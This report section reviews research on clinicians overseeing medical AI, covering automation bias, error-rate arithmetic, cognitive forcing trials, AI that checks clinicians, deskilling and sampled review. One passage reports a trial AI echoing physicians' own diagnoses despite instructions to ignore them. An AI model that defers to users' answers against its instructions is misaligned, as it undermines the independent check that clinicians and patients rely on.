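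Some researchers doubt that anyone can catch AI errors reliably. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, warn against depending on human vigilance and suggest ways to design systems that support it. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, notes that hospitals often buy AI to reduce clinicians' mental workload, but clinicians may have to review its outputs less carefully to get that benefit.

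In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) adds that this kind of oversight moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In his example, an endocrinologist sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, but an AI tool rates it highly suspicious. Accepting the output could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient, and risking liability if the tool was right, so a doctor could recognize the error and still order the biopsy.

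Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins and two co-authors call the burden on physicians "almost superhuman," according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). According to Pakenham-Walsh (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in a *Lancet* viewpoint that oversight by busy clinicians is mostly symbolic, and that legal liability should move to the organizations that design and deploy the tools.

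Training also can't give clinicians information that nobody has published. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that the racial makeup of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020. A nurse trained to ask which patients a tool works badly for may get no answer. Some failures, as described earlier, also can't be detected from a single case.

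Duke Health's *Comment* lists four conditions for effective oversight from a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical way to intervene. A course can provide much of the knowledge, but the hospital has to provide the other three. Without them, trained clinicians may notice errors and let them pass.

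### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose an AI tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and a clinician rejects 60% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the correct ones. The clinician catches 12 errors, misses 8, and rejects 196 of the 980 correct outputs, or about 16 for every error caught.

This harms no patients if rejecting an output only means taking a second look. Suppose the outputs are statements in scribe notes, and comparing one with the transcript takes a minute. The clinician spends about three and a half hours on 208 checks, or 17 minutes per error found, and the correct statements stay in the notes. A hospital might think the checks take too much time.

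Rejecting an output can also lead to mistakes, because the clinician's own judgment may be wrong. If the clinician is right in 80% of the 208 rejected cases, they make about 42 mistakes there and miss another 8 in the outputs they accepted, for a total of about 50, compared with 20 if they had accepted everything. The last column of the table shows how often the clinician must be right in the rejected cases to do no worse than accepting every output.

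| Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Errors caught (of 20) | Sound outputs rejected (of 980) | Accuracy needed in rejected cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 20% | 12 | 196 | 94% |
| 90% | 20% | 18 | 196 | 92% |
| 60% | 5% | 12 | 49 | 80% |

A course that raised the share of errors caught from 60% to 90% would barely change the accuracy needed. Cutting needless rejections from 20% to 5% of correct outputs would help far more, because there are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one. These figures count all mistakes equally, so they matter less where a missed error would be far more serious than a needless rejection.

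The problem gets worse as tools improve. With only 2 errors in 1,000 outputs, the same clinician would reject about 166 sound outputs for each error caught. The clinician would probably also search less carefully and so catch fewer than 60% of the errors.

Some doctors discard good advice in this way. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. Their final diagnoses were correct 95.9% of the time when they accepted its suggestion, compared with 31.7% when they rejected it. Overall, clinicians corrected 384 initial mistakes after seeing the AI's suggestion and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses.

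The cases in which the clinicians rejected the AI may have been harder than the others, so the two percentages don't measure exactly how much harm rejecting it did. The clinicians also had only an image, whereas a doctor in a clinic could examine the ear again or test the patient's hearing. Still, these clinicians' disagreement with the AI was usually a poor reason to overrule it.

### How accurate does the AI need to be?

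Another way to approach the problem is to ask how good an AI must be before an inexperienced nurse can safely use it. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, built a simulation to estimate this. Its main equation is:

error rate = reliance × (1 − AI accuracy)

Reliance is the probability that the nurse follows the AI. It rises with the AI's accuracy and task difficulty, and falls with the nurse's experience. For a novice doing a complex task with an AI that is right 70% of the time, reliance in the simulation is about 88%. The error rate is therefore 0.88 × 0.30, or about 26%.

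The AI would have to be at least 89% accurate to keep errors below 10% for a novice doing complex tasks, and 81% accurate for a nurse with ten years' experience doing simple ones. For a limit of 20%, the figures are 78% and 54%. A hospital could therefore reasonably give a tool to its experienced nurses before its new ones.

Tajima set the effect of AI accuracy on reliance using nine data points from experiments in which 3,502 online volunteers predicted the outcomes of speed dates, and based the effects of experience and difficulty on theory. These thresholds are therefore not findings about nurses. Tajima also assumes that general language models are 50% to 70% accurate on complex clinical tasks, which is probably too low for the strongest models of late 2026.

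People probably don't adjust their reliance enough to match a tool's accuracy. In the volunteers' data, when a tool was 10 percentage points more accurate, people relied on it only about 2 points more. If the equation holds for a tool that is 98% accurate, like the one in the arithmetic above, a novice doing complex work would follow it about 97% of the time and let through about 19 of the 20 errors.

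Tajima also tried a version in which nurses catch and correct some of the wrong advice. If novices corrected half of the wrong advice they would otherwise have followed, the AI accuracy needed to meet the 20% limit for complex tasks would fall from 78% to 52%. This calculation assumes that a nurse who doesn't follow the AI is always right, which weakens it as an argument for training. In a more realistic version, experienced nurses doing simple tasks were right 80% of the time on their own. The error rate was still 8.6% with a perfect AI, because the nurses sometimes overruled it.

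### Changing the order of work

Many proposed redesigns change when the clinician sees the AI's answer. Cognitive forcing requires people to think before they can accept advice, for example by having them do a first read without the AI.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of working with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. Seventy US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own answers. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical references, and could revise their answers after seeing the AI's. In both groups, the AI could then summarize where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and critique each diagnosis.

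| Way of working | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did better with the AI than physicians did without it, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. But for the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

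These results don't show that an unaided first read is a bad idea, because the trial measured accuracy, not the ability to catch mistakes. The AI did better than the physicians, and the researchers planted no errors in its answers, so a workflow could raise scores simply by making physicians copy the AI more. The physicians who answered first sometimes changed their answers for the worse. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

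The second opinion in the trial also had a flaw. Physicians pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case, and the AI seems to have copied them despite instructions to ignore them. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. A hospital could avoid this problem by having the AI analyze the case before it receives the clinician's answer, and hiding the result until the clinician has committed to a diagnosis.

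Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement over the earlier trial, in which access to GPT-4 barely helped doctors. The two trials used the same cases and scoring, and the AI alone did about equally well in both. But 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one, so familiarity with these tools may explain part of the improvement.

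### When the AI starts to fail

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested cognitive forcing with an AI that got worse during the study. Thirty doctors and 18 final-year medical students listened to 40 heart recordings and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. Its actual accuracy was 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before hearing each recording. The other half, the cognitive forcing group, had to classify the recording themselves before seeing the AI's answer.

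Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block the AI was wrong every time, so anyone who noticed could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite answer. Participants who classified the recordings themselves before seeing the AI's answers scored 52% in that block, compared with 65% for the others. The first group's unaided answers had not become less accurate, so they were abandoning correct judgments after seeing the AI's.

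Only 12.5% of participants reported the decline without a prompt, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked about changes in the system. Self-doubt may explain part of this. In the group that answered first, participants lost confidence in their own classifications sooner than they lost trust in the AI. They had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, so they may have taken the growing number of disagreements as a sign that they were getting worse.

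The experiment has limits. Participants could not examine a patient, and no real tool is likely to fall from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. In the last block, the picture of the heart sound came from a different recording, which was meant as a further clue but may have confused people. Nobody had trained the participants to watch for a failing system. A lesson could teach them to treat a run of disagreements as a possible fault in the tool and report it, but nobody has tested whether this helps.

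*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which cognitive forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, in tasks that required a single decision. But the paper also describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

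### Letting the AI check the clinician

A more radical redesign reverses the roles, so the clinician makes the decision and the AI looks for mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied such a tool at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. It reads the record as the clinician types and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians may ignore a yellow signal and must open and acknowledge a red one, but they still make every decision.

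The study covered 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool than among those who didn't. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, whose model the tool uses.

This arrangement makes the AI's errors less dangerous. A false alarm usually takes the clinician only a moment to consider, and if the AI misses a mistake, the clinician is no worse off than before, provided they haven't come to rely on the green signal. It also works well when errors are rare, because the clinician doesn't have to inspect hundreds of correct outputs to find a few bad ones.

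Clinicians still needed help to use the AI tool well. An earlier version gave feedback only on request. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. With the new version, the benefit grew after Penda began encouraging its use. The share of visits that initially triggered a red signal fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes the tool flagged. The study didn't measure whether they also learned to catch the tool's mistakes.

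A tool that offers diagnoses throughout a visit is riskier. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI's suggestions raised the share of cases in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis from 62% to 75%. When the AI's top suggestion was wrong, doctors put the same wrong diagnosis first in 56% of cases if they could see the suggestion and 39% if they couldn't. That difference could be due to chance. Doctors who couldn't see the suggestion presumably made the same mistake because hard cases mislead both people and software, so counting every shared mistake as automation bias would overstate the bias.

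### Does using AI erode the skill?

A tool that weakens clinicians' diagnostic skills would also weaken their ability to check its output. The best-known evidence of this deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel, some of which can turn into cancer. AI can mark these growths on the screen.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centers began using AI routinely. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 points). According to The Hospitalist, all of the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the result.

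The study used existing records and did not randomly assign patients or doctors, so other changes might explain the drop in detection rates. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone had caused it. The drop was also larger at centers that had started with higher detection rates, as would be expected if some of those rates had been unusually high by chance.

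A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The figures show how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
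| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had the AI. Without it, they performed about as well as they had before, allowing for differences between patients, so they had neither lost skill nor learned much from the tool. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, too few to show much about them individually. The results make a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely for the experienced doctors, but the two studies counted different growths, and a longer period with AI might have had more effect.

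Never-skilling, or failing to develop a skill because AI does the work, is harder to study because there is no earlier performance to compare against. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an argument by Ke and colleagues that draws on the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance helps learners who have no mental model of a problem but can get in the way once they have formed one. Never-skilling can also happen late in a career. A cardiologist with 20 years' experience who has rarely seen a particular rash may never learn to recognize it if an AI always names it first.

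*Flight rules for clinical AI* therefore suggests restricting trainees' access to AI in patient care until they have basic clinical skills, much as Rehman proposed for scribes. This makes sense for skills they will need to check the tool, such as examining a chest. But there is little evidence that AI harms trainees under supervision. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* reports that, among the 372 senior students in the supervised study mentioned earlier, those who used AI more later rated their own AI literacy and critical thinking higher, though self-ratings can't establish whether AI harms trainees.

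AHRQ mentions the generation effect, in which people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. A doctor who uses an AI scribe instead of writing notes may therefore remember less of each visit, and doctors often rely on memory to check the scribe's draft.

### When the model is better, or works alone

Some models do better alone than clinicians who use them, as GPT-4 did in the trial described earlier. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) compares such tests to board exams, which capture only part of clinical practice, but the results raise the possibility that a human reviewer makes the outcome worse. In Schlicker's experiment, the AI was correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, while participants who had its advice were correct on 81%.

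Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for oversight. The clinician and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or they should at least do no worse than the clinician alone. A hospital needs to choose between these standards because, with a strong model, they can meet the second even if the clinician's review adds nothing.

Clinicians can check a model's facts even if they are worse than it at diagnosis. In Everett's trial, the AI wrote that a patient had a fever. One physician pointed out that the case didn't mention one, and the AI agreed that a temperature of 99.6°F was not technically a fever. As models improve, courses could reasonably spend less time on overruling diagnoses and more on checking what information the model received and how it used it.

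Other systems give a result without any specialist checking it. Sánchez describes a trial of an AI that checks people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. The trial included 900 people, and no specialist reviewed their images at the clinic. The AI correctly cleared 90.7% of people without retinopathy and detected 87.2% of cases, so about 13 of every 100 people with the condition would receive a false all-clear. Sánchez classes this as autonomous screening, where the usual advice to compare the output with one's own reading doesn't apply.

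The clinician can still recognize that a result doesn't fit the patient. Someone who reports a sudden loss of vision needs an eye examination whatever the AI found. Staff can also check that the photographs belong to the right patient and that the system is meant for that kind of patient. They need to know that a negative result makes disease less likely but doesn't rule it out, so that they don't dismiss new symptoms because of it.

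When a doctor reviews only a sample of an AI's decisions, the review serves to track the error rate rather than to catch every error. Suppose an AI that renews prescriptions gets 2% of its decisions wrong, and a doctor checks 50 at random each week. The sample would contain one error on average, and none in 36% of weeks. If the error rate doubled to 4%, the sample would still contain no more than one error in 40% of weeks, so a single week's review could easily miss the change. Over ten weeks, the expected count would rise from 10 to 20, which is much easier to notice if someone keeps a running total.

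These calculations assume that the doctor catches every error in the sample. A doctor who catches 60% would find about 6 errors in ten weeks at the old rate and 12 at the new one. Training could make the review more accurate, but it can't protect patients whose prescriptions nobody checked. Those patients depend on the pharmacist, the hospital's monitoring, and their own doctor asking at the next visit how the medicine is working.
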